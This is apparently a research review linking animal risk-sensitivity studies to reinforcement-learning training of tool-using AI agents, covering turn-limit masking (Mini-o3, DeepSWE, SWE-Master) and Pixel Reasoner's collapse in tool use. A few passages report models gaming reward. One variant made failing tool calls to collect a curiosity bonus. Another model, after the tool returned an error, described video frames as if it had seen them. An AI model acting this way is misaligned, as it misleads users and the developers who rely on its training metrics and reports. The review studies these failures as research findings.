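*The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (Buchkremer and Reinhold, 2010) reached a similar conclusion with other rules. Simple rules that maximised long-term intake led simulated foragers to prefer constant amounts and variable delays, as Bateson and Kacelnik saw in starlings.

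### The hot stove effect

The hot stove effect is a learned bias against risky and unfamiliar options. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, explains the name with a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. James March found the bias in simulations in 1996, and Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, traced it to the habit of repeating what has succeeded. A learner that overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates an option stops trying it and does not find out.

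In a small example that can be solved exactly, a learner chooses between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The learner keeps a running average of the risky option's rewards and returns to that option as long as the average is at least 0.5, so it abandons the risky option permanently as soon as losses outnumber wins.

Let a be the probability that this ever happens, starting from level. Either the first visit is a loss, or it is a win and the learner later has to fall back by one step twice. So

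a = (1 − p) + p a²

For p above one half, the solution is a = (1 − p)/p. For p equal to one half, it is 1.

| Chance that the risky option pays | Its average reward | Learners that leave after one visit | Learners that ever leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 10% | 11% |

When the two options are equally good, every learner ends up choosing the safe one, three quarters of them within nine visits. When the risky option gives a reward 60% of the time, it is the better choice, but two thirds of learners still abandon it and from then on receive 0.5 per visit instead of 0.6.

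Forced visits help less than one might expect. If an experimenter makes learners try the risky option ten times before they may choose, 41% still eventually abandon the 60% option. The junco and starling experiments protected better against this by continuing the forced trials between free choices.

Few real learners give up an option completely, though earlier theory, including Denrell's own, assumed that they might. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) examined what happens if bad luck only makes them sample it less. In one example, an option pays 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if those results average above zero, or once more if they don't. On average, learners end up estimating the payoff at −0.14, and about 59% finish with an estimate below zero. The bias grows with the variability of the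 payoffs and fades as samples accumulate. It reverses if the learner samples more after bad results, as an agent does when it retries a failed call.

Better statistics don't entirely remove the problem. Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, which weigh their evidence correctly given what they knew beforehand. Their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs are normally distributed, most of them end up too pessimistic and a minority overestimate by a larger amount.

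People don't always behave this way. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, by Biele, Erev and Ert, reports two experiments in which the payoffs of a risky option changed over time. The typical participant did not become risk-averse. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss. Even after a loss, they chose the risky option more often than they did after a safe choice, and this inertia gave them a chance to find out that its payoffs had improved.

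### An agent that keeps sampling at random

GRPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions directly. It doesn't keep an estimate of what each tool is worth and pick the highest. Suppose the agent uses a tool in a share π of its attempts. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update changes the log-odds of using the tool in proportion to

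π(1 − π) × (average reward with the tool − average reward without it)

The variance of the rewards doesn't appear. If the tool pays 1 or 0 with equal chance and doing without it pays 0.5, lucky and unlucky groups cancel out on average. If the tool pays 60% of the time, the average update increases its use, even just after a run of bad luck. (The division can distort this, but in the earlier example of checking before acting it favoured the riskier plan.)

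So the exact result for the running-average learner doesn't carry over, but the agent still learns about a tool only by using it. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the agent uses the tool half the time and about 0.01 when it uses it 1% of the time, so recovery is about 25 times slower from 1% use. At that rate, many groups will contain no attempt that uses the tool, so the agent can't learn from them that the tool works.

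| Share of attempts that use the tool | Groups of 8 with no such attempt | Groups of 64 with no such attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

Something like this could explain why the model Pixel Reasoner stopped using its image tools. But good luck can also entrench tool use. If the agent uses the tool in 99% of attempts, its groups rarely include an attempt without it, so the agent has little chance to discover that the tool is unnecessary. Chance alone should therefore make training runs differ, with some dropping a useful tool and others overusing a poor one. If repeated runs from different random starting points nearly all drop the same tool, developers should look for another cause, such as failures that lower the average reward for using it.

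Larger groups should weaken the effect because they are less often misleading. The tool that gives a reward 60% of the time looks worse than a sure reward of 0.5 in 40% of groups with a single call, 18% of groups with four calls, and about 9% of groups with 32. Smaller training steps also help, because one misleading group can't push use of the tool close to zero before other groups correct it. A bonus for exploration, or a minimum probability of calling each tool, keeps the agent gathering evidence about the tools.

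These remedies have a drawback. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning makes a learner more willing to take risks and try new things, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. An agent trained with very small steps would take longer to stop using a search engine that never works.

Within a single attempt, the agent may behave more like the running-average learner. It can read its earlier failures in its context, and one timeout may lead it to avoid the tool for the rest of the attempt. If the failure was temporary, the agent won't find out unless it tries the tool again. Training could strengthen or weaken this avoidance, depending on whether the agent scored better in attempts where it retried.

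### Ants that could not stop sampling

The bees' caution may instead come from how they perceive sweetness. If an animal senses sweetness on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the sugar feels like the same increase. A mixture of weak and strong drops then feels as sweet as their geometric average (for two values, the square root of their product), which is always below the ordinary average.

De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues tested this on black garden ants in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021). Each ant made eight training visits to a drop of sugar solution at the end of a runway. The drop's scent alternated between visits. With one scent the solution was always the same strength, and with the other it was alternately weak and strong. The ant then walked into a Y-shaped maze with one scent on each arm and no sugar. The table gives sugar concentrations in moles per litre.

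| Safe drop | Risky drops | Ordinary average of the risky drops | Geometric average | Ants that chose the safe scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 58 of 64 (91%) |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 28 of 64 (44%) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 13 of 64 (20%) |

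In the second row, ants turned down an option with 45% more sugar. In the third, the geometric averages were equal and the ants were indifferent, as De Agrò and colleagues had predicted. In the fourth, the ants should have clearly preferred the risky scent but did not, perhaps because they value all solutions above 1.5 about equally. Overall, the geometric average predicted the ants' choices significantly better than the ordinary average did.

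The hot stove effect can't explain these results, because every ant visited each scent four times whether it liked the scent or not. A very short memory doesn't explain them either. For half the ants, the last risky drop before the test was the strong one, and an ant that judged each scent by its latest visit should have preferred the risky scent. In the first experiment, the order of weak and strong drops made no detectable difference.

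De Agrò and colleagues acknowledge that the energy budget rule also fits, since these ants can survive more than a week without food and so were never close to a shortfall. They also cite an earlier experiment in which whole colonies, given a similar choice, picked the safe and the risky feeder equally often, so a bias in every individual need not appear in the colony's choices.

The ants' kind of caution has no obvious counterpart in GRPO, which uses the reward exactly as the program returns it. With a graded reward, a developer could add one by setting the reward to, for example, the logarithm of the number of useful pages found.

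### Variability relative to the average

If animals judge quantities in proportion, a spread of 2 microlitres should matter more around an average of 2 than around an average of 20. Shafir measured this relative spread with the coefficient of variation. *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2004) details his earlier re-analysis. In 49 experiments on animals with enough food, the coefficient explained a third of the variation in how strongly they preferred the constant option. In the experiments on bees and wasps with varying amounts of nectar, it explained 71%, while the standard deviation and the variance each explained almost nothing on their own.

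The coefficient of variation had a smaller advantage over the variance in predicting people's choices. Weber and colleagues collected 226 choices from 20 studies that all described the odds to participants in numbers or charts. For monetary gains, a statistical model that included the coefficient explained 62% of the variation in choices, compared with 52% for one that used the variance. Participants' choices followed the coefficient much more closely in a new experiment where they had to learn the payoffs by repeated sampling, as a bee does.

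Perception and learning models both predict that the coefficient of variation will matter, so this finding doesn't decide between them. It also suggests caution about applying the bee results to tools. Real's first variable flower had a coefficient of 141%, while a tool that works on 90% of calls has a coefficient of only 33%. Shafir's fitted line predicts that an animal would choose a constant option over one with a coefficient of 33% about 56% of the time if their averages were equal. At ordinary failure rates, the loss of average reward may therefore matter more than the variability.

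### Animals that persist longer after unreliable rewards

By contrast, a rat that has received food for only some of its lever presses will keep pressing longer after the food stops than a rat that received food every time. This is one of the best-known findings about unreliable rewards. Psychologists call it the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction means the decline of a learned response when its reward ends.

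One explanation is that the end of the food is harder to notice when food was already intermittent. A rat used to food on every press has evidence of a change after one miss, but a rat used to food on half its presses would see five misses in a row 3% of the time even if nothing had changed. By the same arithmetic, if a tool normally fails independently on 10% of calls, an agent used to it has good reason to suspect an outage after two failures in a row, since chance alone would produce them only 1% of the time.

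Another explanation is that the animal has learned to carry on after a miss because food followed in the past. GRPO could teach an agent the same thing, provided the tool failures are transient. If an agent retries a failed call and the attempt scores above its group's average, training makes every choice in that attempt more likely, including the retry. An agent trained on perfect tools never has such an attempt, so its training doesn't directly teach it how to respond to a failure.

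The two findings are compatible. Real's bees could leave a variable flower for a constant one nearby, whereas a rat in a typical extinction experiment has one lever and can only press it or stop. The same animal might prefer the steady source when it has a choice and persist with the erratic one when it doesn't. An experimenter could test agents for both behaviours by training one copy with tools that never fail and another with tools that sometimes fail temporarily. To measure persistence, the experimenter could permanently switch off a tool that has no alternative and count how many times each copy calls it before giving up. To measure attitude to risk, the experimenter could offer each copy a choice between a steady tool and an erratic one that perform equally well on average.

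## Mini-o3: scoring unfinished attempts as failures

One of the clearest cases of training that makes a language model stop early involves no broken tools. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model to find small details in large images, and capped every training attempt at six turns. The model learned to answer too soon when they scored unfinished attempts as failures. Leaving those attempts out of the update made it search longer and answer correctly more often.

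### Searching an image by zooming

Mini-o3 is a small model with seven billion parameters. On each turn, it writes some reasoning, then either marks a rectangle of the picture to enlarge or gives its final answer. It can zoom into the original picture or any earlier crop, so it can return to an earlier view if a crop doesn't help. In one example, it took 18 turns to find a round road sign in a picture of a lakeside village and read the number 30 on it.

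Lai and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 worked examples of such searches. They then trained it with GRPO in groups of 16 attempts. Half the questions were new, with small targets, many distracting objects and high-resolution images. Another language model graded the answers, and correct answers received a reward of 1. Attempts that used up their six turns or 32,000 tokens of context without answering received 0. More than 20% of attempts ended this way at the start of training.

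An unfinished attempt might have reached the right answer with one more zoom, but GRPO gives it the same negative advantage as a wrong answer and applies that advantage to every zoom in the attempt. A model that guesses on its third turn at least has some chance of a reward. Lai and colleagues describe the result as a collapse into an "answer earlier" strategy.

### How the mask works

Their remedy, over-turn masking, starts from the usual GRPO advantages, calculated over the whole group with unfinished attempts counting as 0. It then gives each attempt a mask, M:

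M = 1 if the attempt stayed within both limits, otherwise 0

masked advantage = M × advantage

An unfinished attempt now has a masked advantage of 0, so it does not directly make any of its choices more or less likely. Finally, the trainer averages over the finished attempts instead of the whole group:

update = sum of the attempts' contributions / sum of M

Without this last change, a group with many unfinished attempts would produce a weaker update.

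Suppose that in a group of eight, three attempts are correct, three are wrong and two are unfinished.

| Treatment of the unfinished attempts | Each correct attempt | Each wrong attempt | Each unfinished attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, as in Mini-o3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Removed before the mean is calculated | +1.00 | −1.00 | No advantage |

Even with masking, the update still favors finishing. The two unfinished attempts lower the group mean, so the advantages of the six finished attempts add up to +1.55. Training therefore makes whatever those six have in common more likely, including answering within six turns. If the model's only choice were whether to finish or keep searching, masking would remove two thirds of the pressure to finish in this group. Removing the unfinished attempts before calculating the mean would remove all of the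 pressure, because the finished attempts' advantages would then add up to zero.

### Longer searches and more correct answers

Lai and colleagues trained the model with and without the mask, keeping the six-turn limit in both cases, and tested it on three sets of questions.

| | Hard | Medium | Easy | Average turns per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 32.2% | 45.7% | 61.1% | 3.0 |
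| With the mask | 44.4% | 47.9% | 67.4% | 5.5 |

Mini-o3 also reports what share of the correct answers on the hard questions took a given number of turns. The last two columns of the next table show those shares multiplied by the accuracy figures above, which assumes that both sets of results describe the same models.

| Turns | Share of correct answers, no mask | Share of correct answers, mask | Correct per 100 attempts, no mask | Correct per 100 attempts, mask |
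|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 69.4% | 53.3% | 22.3 | 23.7 |
| 4–7 | 29.5% | 32.4% | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| 8–15 | 1.1% | 12.2% | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 16–31 | 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0.9 |

The masked model solved about as many hard questions in one to three turns as the other model, and solved more by searching for longer. It therefore gained slow successes without giving up quick ones, although the shares alone might suggest a trade-off. About half of its 12-point advantage came from attempts of eight turns or more, which training never allowed.

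Penalising unfinished attempts seems to have made the model stop earlier than even a tight limit required. If the test had stopped at seven turns, one more than in training, the model trained without the mask would have got about 32% of the hard questions right, and the masked model about 38%. Some of the harm may have been unrelated to length. The mask helped more on easy questions than on medium ones, which longer searches don't obviously explain. Lai and colleagues also argue that scoring an attempt of unknown correctness as wrong adds noise to training, which could affect questions of any difficulty.

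The masked model's accuracy on the hard questions kept rising as Lai and colleagues raised the test limit from 4 turns to 32. Only 1.1% of the other model's correct answers took eight turns or more, so allowing it 32 turns instead of seven would have added less than half a percentage point to its accuracy.

Both models had the same tool and the same limit, so the difference between them came from how training treated attempts that hit the limit. But Lai and colleagues report no repeat training runs, and they compare turn counts only for correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how long either model searched before giving a wrong answer.

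### When a retry uses up a turn

Mini-o3's turn limit was fixed and tool failures are random, but they interact because each retry uses a turn. Suppose a search needs five successful zooms and then an answer, which takes all six allowed turns. If each call has a 10% chance of a transient failure, all five zooms work the first time in 59% of attempts. In the other 41%, the agent has to retry and runs out of turns. A search that needs only three zooms has two turns to spare and runs out less than 1% of the time.

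Because of the limit, a failure that a retry could overcome leaves the long search unfinished but rarely the short one, much as a time limit cuts off only a tool's slow results when its delays vary. If unfinished attempts score 0, the agent has a reason to shorten its searches. Masking those attempts instead would remove most of that reason. This is a prediction, because no one injected failures into Mini-o3's training.

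Masking keeps unfinished attempts from being punished but cannot reward them, so training never reinforces a search that is too long to finish within the limit. In one version of Mini-o3, each image could have up to 12 million pixels instead of 1 or 2 million. Large images fill the context quickly and leave room for few turns. That model answered almost immediately, averaging 1.0 turns, probably because longer searches rarely finished. Lai and colleagues call this premature "early stopping". The model got 36.1% of the hard questions right, compared with 48.0% for the version with 2 million pixels.

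The turn limit during training may matter even when the images are small. Lai and colleagues report that cutting it from 16 turns to six shortened training from ten days to about three, with "negligible impact on test accuracy". But when they compared limits of six and 12 turns, accuracy with six levelled off after about 150 training steps, while accuracy with 12 rose more slowly but ended up higher.

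### The same mask on a web-research agent

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li et al., 2026) applied a similar mask to a web-research agent limited to eight turns. Between 10% and 15% of the agent's attempts hit a limit and ended without an answer. As in Mini-o3, these attempts are left out of the update but still count toward the group average. They count as −0.2, lower than the 0 for a properly formatted wrong answer, which leaves some pressure on the agent to finish.

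Scoring unfinished attempts as failures lowered the web agent's results on four sets of questions by 1.3 to 4.2 points out of 100, much less than the 12 points on Mini-o3's hard questions. One likely reason is that the web agent had the same eight-turn limit in testing as in training, so it could not benefit from longer searches, which produced about half of Mini-o3's gain. Its search software also repeated a request up to five times after a time-out or temporary error, so a brief failure would rarely have used up a turn. Zeng and colleagues do not report the number of tool calls when unfinished attempts were scored as failures, so it is unclear whether that agent stopped earlier or just chose worse searches.

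Mini-o3 still penalises an attempt if the agent writes a tool call in an invalid format, and the trainer ends the attempt at that point. The researchers adopted this rule because a smaller model, which at first received an error message and could carry on, often collapsed into producing malformed calls after about 40 training steps.

### Does masking encourage aimless searching?

Some unfinished attempts deserve a penalty. An agent that zooms into the same corner of an image six times has wasted its turns, but masking removes the penalty for it as well as for an agent that was close to the answer.

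Mini-o3 shows little sign of searching endlessly. Its attempts at the test questions averaged 6.3 turns overall and 5.5 when correct, which implies that unsuccessful attempts averaged seven or eight, far below the test limit of 32. The remaining pressure to finish may help explain this.

Masking doesn't guarantee long searches either. It can protect those a model already makes, but it doesn't teach a model to start making them. In *IMAgent*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025) masked over-long attempts when training an agent that works with several images at once, partly to avoid suppressing long exploration. They also gave a bonus for correct answers that used a tool. The agent still averaged only 1.0 to 1.7 tool calls per question on four benchmarks, although training allowed five. Those questions may not have needed more. But when Lai and colleagues left out the worked examples that came before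 reinforcement learning, Mini-o3 also averaged 1.0 turns, even with the mask.

The best evidence for the objection is *Video-o3* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which copied Mini-o3's mask for a model that answers questions about long videos by selecting clips to inspect. A correct answer earned a bonus that shrank with each tool call beyond a reference number. Without this deduction, the number of turns grew out of control, and the model often reached the test limit without answering. Accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.4 to 1.9 points lower than with the deduction.

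The mask may not have caused this growth by itself. The bonus also encourages the model to use its tool, and training without the bonus failed to get tool use started. A run with the bonus but neither the mask nor the deduction would help separate their effects. The extra turns were sometimes useful. With the deduction in place, raising the test limit from two turns to eight increased accuracy from 67.4% to 72.1% on one benchmark, though only from 46.8% to 47.6% on another.

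### Time-outs in coding agents

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent whose training masks attempts that reach the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute time-out. A time-out can occur because the model writes too much or because the sandbox runs slowly, so the mask covers some tool failures. The team had once crashed the software that managed its sandboxes by running thousands of them in parallel, so slow sandboxes were a realistic concern.

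The team had a different reason for masking. An agent might fix a bug by accident in its first ten steps and then edit files at random until it ran out of time. The code could still pass the tests, and training would then reward every step, including the random edits. Masking withholds that reward, so the agent is rewarded only if it submits its work. In a comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model, Together AI found that the mask prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a run with the mask, the agent wrote less at each step but took more steps. The team does not give step counts for a run without the mask, so it's unclear whether masking caused the increase.

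*SWE-Master* (2026), which trained another coding agent, reports the opposite result. With DeepSWE's mask, the agent's reward fell steadily and training collapsed. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its work. When the researchers graded the code these attempts left behind, 24.3% had already solved the problem. Mini-o3's unfinished attempts could not be graded this way, because an unfinished image search leaves no answer.

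The researchers therefore submitted the code automatically whenever an attempt reached a limit. Correct code scored 1 if the agent submitted it and 0.5 if the software did. They also told the agent after each turn how many turns it had left.

*SWE-Master* uses groups of four attempts and compares each attempt with the average of the other three. The next table shows the resulting advantages in two hypothetical groups.

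| Attempt | Reward | Advantage if two others submit correct code and one fails | Advantage if all three others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submits correct code | 1 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| Software submits correct code at the limit | 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| Code is wrong | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

The agent learns to submit when a problem is easy, but a slow attempt still gets a reward if it is the only one in its group to solve a hard problem. An attempt that wanders without solving the problem is penalised whenever another attempt in its group succeeds.

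*SWE-Master* reports that attempts grew longer under automatic submission, the method that worked, so the lack of a check on aimless searching may not explain why the masked version collapsed. It attributes its disagreement with DeepSWE to the agents' starting points. DeepSWE learned by reinforcement learning alone on easier problems, while SWE-Master's agent had already learned from many long examples. No experiment tested this explanation by varying only the starting point.

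*SWE-Master* still masks attempts in which the sandbox fails to start or a server returns an error. But it treats a 90-minute time-out like any other limit, so an agent that would have submitted correct code gets at most half the reward if a slow machine makes it run out of time.

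## Pixel Reasoner: a model that stops using its image tools

A model can also drop a tool because it hasn't yet learned to use it well. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision model with seven billion parameters to answer questions about images and videos. The model could use one tool to enlarge a rectangle of a picture and another to pick out up to eight frames from a 16-frame video. When only correct answers earned reward, the share of training attempts that used a tool fell from about 55% to zero within 240 steps.

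### The learning trap

Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap" and give two reasons for it. The model was better at reasoning in text than at using the tools, so attempts with a tool earned less reward. It could also answer many of the training questions without a tool, so it could avoid tools and still earn reward. As training made tool calls rarer, the model got less practice, and it stopped using the tools before it was skilled enough for them to improve its results.

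The handicap was largest before any training. When the original model, Qwen2.5-VL, had only a description of the tools, it used them in 20.2% of attempts. Of those attempts, 40.6% ran into an execution error, 36.2% ended in a wrong answer and 23.2% in a right one. With text alone, the model was right 49.5% of the time. Execution errors don't fully explain the gap, because even the tool attempts that ran without one were right only about 39% of the time. (The model may have tried the tools on harder questions, which would exaggerate the difference.)

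Su and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on 7,500 worked examples, of which 5,500 used a tool. In some of these, the model looks in the wrong place and then corrects itself. This training raised tool use to about 55%, but attempts with a tool still did worse than text-only attempts, and the model stopped using tools during reinforcement learning unless it had a further incentive to use them.

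### A bonus for trying

The remedy was a curiosity bonus, which rewards the model for using a tool on questions where it rarely does so. A second term charges for using tools too often. With the values that Su and colleagues chose,

reward = correctness + 0.5 × max(0.3 − u, 0) × T + 0.05 × min(1 − n, 0)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and u is the share of attempts at the question that use a tool. T is 1 if this attempt uses a tool and 0 otherwise, and n is its number of tool operations. The formula is meant to encourage tool use in at least 30% of attempts, with no more than one operation in each. An attempt can exceed that limit, but the formula subtracts 0.05 for every operation after the first.

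If one attempt in a group of eight uses a tool, its bonus is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or 0.0875, so a correct answer after one zoom receives a reward of 1.0875. After three zooms, the reward is 0.9875, slightly less than for a correct answer reached by text reasoning alone. If two attempts use a tool, each gets a bonus of only 0.025, and if three or more do, there is no bonus.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the effect of this small bonus is very uneven. The next table gives the advantage of the only attempt that uses a tool, which it does once.

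| The seven text-only attempts | The attempt with a tool | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right, two wrong | Wrong | −1.29 | −1.17 |
| Five right, two wrong | Right | +0.58 | +0.74 |
| All right | Right | 0 | +2.65 |
| All wrong | Wrong | 0 | +2.65 |

The bonus barely reduces the penalty for a zoom that leads to a wrong answer. It matters most when all eight attempts at a question get the same result, because their rewards then differ only by the bonus. The model can practise using its tools on those questions without losing reward, but training also reinforces tool calls that did not help.

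With the bonus, tool use still fell for the first 50 steps, then stayed level for about 150. After step 200 it climbed to around 80%. The bonus can't explain most of that climb, since it disappears once 30% of attempts use a tool. Beyond that point, tool use must have grown because it led to correct answers, which is good evidence that the early losses came from a lack of skill.

The bonus alone was not enough to sustain tool use. Ignoring the division, it can offset a gap in success rate of at most 8.75 percentage points, but the original model's success rate was about 26 points lower with tools. In a run without the worked examples, tool use started at about 20% and fell to zero. Mini-o3 likewise averaged a single turn when Lai and colleagues left out its worked examples.

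### What giving up the tools cost

Su and colleagues tested the models on fine details in images (V*), counting (TallyQA), videos (MVBench) and infographics (InfographicVQA).

| Model | Tool use late in training | V* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 |
| Worked examples only | – | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | None | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
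| With the bonus, but no examples of self-correction | Rising, with many errors | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Full method | About 80% | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

Abandoning the tools lowered the average score by about 2.5 points, a modest loss. The model that abandoned them still beat the original by almost 11 points on V*.

The model trained without examples of self-correction used its tools increasingly often, yet it scored lower on all four tests than the model that had stopped using them. It earned the curiosity bonus by making calls that failed, then worked out its answer from text. In one published example of this kind of failure, the frame-selection tool returns an error and the model describes the frames as if it had seen them. In another, the model notes the problem and answers anyway. A developer who tracked only the number of tool calls would have thought training was going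 well.

### Other ways to reward tool use

In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) reused the Pixel Reasoner data and reward in their own training software. Their model scored 82.7% on V* with the full reward and 78.8% with a reward for accuracy alone. With the accuracy-only reward, its tool calls fell to zero within a few training steps. The decline occurred in separate experiments with different software, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

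Tool use also fell when Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write database queries, but the drop seems to have been harmless. The model learned to predict what simple queries would return and no longer needed to run them. In a web-search task, tool calls increased sharply. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each task depends on its tool. But they also gave the web-search agent an extra 0.1 reward for calling a tool and gave the database agent no such bonus, which may explain part of the difference.

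Rewarding curiosity can also lead to a lot of disorderly tool use. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trained a model with six kinds of tool, including ones that outline objects, track them through a video and read text. Unlike Su's, Zhou's curiosity reward favours steps whose visual results a small predictor fails to predict. Used alone, it raised the share of steps that were valid tool calls but lowered a measure of how well successive steps fitted together, and the model hopped from tool to tool. A reward for coherence alone led to redundant steps that stayed too close to one place. Combining the two, with a light penalty for invalid actions and long chains, gave the best results on both measures. Some of the gain in coherence is expected, because the measure closely resembles the reward.

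Rewarding tool calls for their quality avoids rewarding useless ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Illusion to Intention* that rewarding only the final answer can favour a plausible guess over a series of zooms that might go wrong. They also report that DeepEyes, another model that zooms, answered 89.1% of V* questions correctly although its zooms were only 57% accurate. Their method rewards a zoom that sufficiently overlaps the relevant part of the picture and penalises one that doesn't. An attempt without a zoom is neither rewarded nor penalised in this way, so a model whose zooms usually miss can still gain by not zooming.

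Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, removed that option by teaching tool skill before answer accuracy. In the first stage, the reward depends on how well the model operates the tools (and on the format of its output), whether or not it could answer the question. For zooming, the score is

score = 2TP / (2TP + 0.1FP + FN)

where TP is the area of the target inside the crop, FP is the irrelevant area inside it and FN is the part of the target left out. A crop that contains the whole target but is ten times as large scores 0.69, about the same as a perfectly placed crop that captures only half of it (0.67). This suits a beginner, because a loose crop still shows the model what it needs.

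In the second stage, Dong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and proper format, but not tool calls. The model typically used its tools more as the stage went on. When the researchers combined the tool and accuracy rewards in a single stage, models often went back to reasoning in text. As in Pixel Reasoner, a model that was already good at using its tools kept using them when it was rewarded for correct answers.

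### Less harm, but few hard cases rescued

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, examined what such training improves. They trained two models with a zoom tool, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them throughout training with and without the tool. Qwen3-VL had earlier training on the tool, while Qwen2.5-VL had none. The figures are percentages averaged over six sets of questions.

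| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | After | Qwen3-VL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Wrong after a call, on questions the model could answer without the tool | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Right after a call, on questions it could not answer without the tool | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |

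Most of the improvement also appeared when the tool was absent. For Qwen2.5-VL, training greatly reduced how often zooming led the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right. Training barely changed how often zooming corrected an answer that would otherwise have been wrong, and the confidence intervals for that rate before and after training overlap widely.

The last row understates what the models learned, because the questions that a trained model still can't answer without the tool are harder than those it failed at first. Ma and colleagues found that, among the questions each model had failed at the start, tool calls led to correct answers on substantially more by the end. There was little improvement on the questions that the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

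Across three sets of questions, Qwen2.5-VL still got 370 of these persistent failures wrong even with the tool available. It made no tool call in 271 of them. Ma and colleagues inspected 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have zoomed in on the image in 82 cases. If that sample is representative, about 60% of the 370 failures were missed opportunities to zoom. In the 99 cases where the model did call the tool, it chose the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times, and in the other 10 the target was still too hard to make out.

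So a model can be too reluctant to use a tool even when its tool use hasn't collapsed. A simple bonus did not fix this. When Ma and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for correct answers that involved a tool call, Qwen2.5-VL used the tool to correct more answers it would otherwise have gotten wrong, but tool use also made it miss more answers it would otherwise have gotten right.

Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-VL kept using the tool in Ma's training, whereas Su and colleagues started from the same model and saw tool use disappear when they rewarded only accuracy. Tool use may have lasted in Ma's training because about 80% of the data came from collections made up mainly of questions about high-resolution images, chosen to encourage zooming. The learning trap may depend on how many questions the model can answer without the tool. An experimenter could test this by changing only the mix of questions.

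### Unskilled use and unreliable tools

Practice can teach a model to choose a better region of the image, but it can't prevent server timeouts. Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time when it reasons in text alone. With a working tool, its accuracy is 40% before practice and 70% after, and any attempt in which the tool fails is unsuccessful.

| | Tool never fails | Fails in 10% of attempts | Fails in 30% of attempts |
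|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with the tool | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Practised model with the tool | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Text alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a failure rate of 10%, the tool is still worth learning, but the beginner's disadvantage grows from 10 points to 14. Random failures therefore make the learning trap harder to escape, and a bonus that was large enough with a reliable tool may be too small. At 30%, text is the better choice even for the practised model. A curiosity bonus would then keep the model calling a tool it should drop. Tool use might level off as it did in Pixel Reasoner and never climb.

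This changes if the model can answer from text after a failed call. At a 30% failure rate, the practised model would then succeed 64% of the time, and the tool would be worth using. Practice can teach the model to fall back on text, though it can't make the tool more reliable.

Counting errors is not enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Zhou audited the tool calls in 1,500 samples and found failure rates from 7.5% for reading text to 17.3% for locating a moment in a video. The audit counted a call as failed if its output fell short of a quality threshold, so a poorly chosen call and a faulty tool could look the same. Repeating the identical call helps distinguish them, because a call with invalid coordinates will fail every time, whereas one that failed during a brief outage will work once the outage ends. To detect a lasting outage, a developer can send the tool a call that is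 known to work.

The feedback loop in Pixel Reasoner should also occur in an agent with unreliable tools, because GRPO makes tool use rarer whenever attempts with the tool earn less reward, whatever the cause. The decline resembles the hot stove effect, although it began with a real difference in average reward and not with a few unlucky calls. The loop also requires a way to do the task without the tool that earns more reward. A vision model can answer from the picture it already has, but an agent that must look up today's exchange rate can't do without its search engine so easily.

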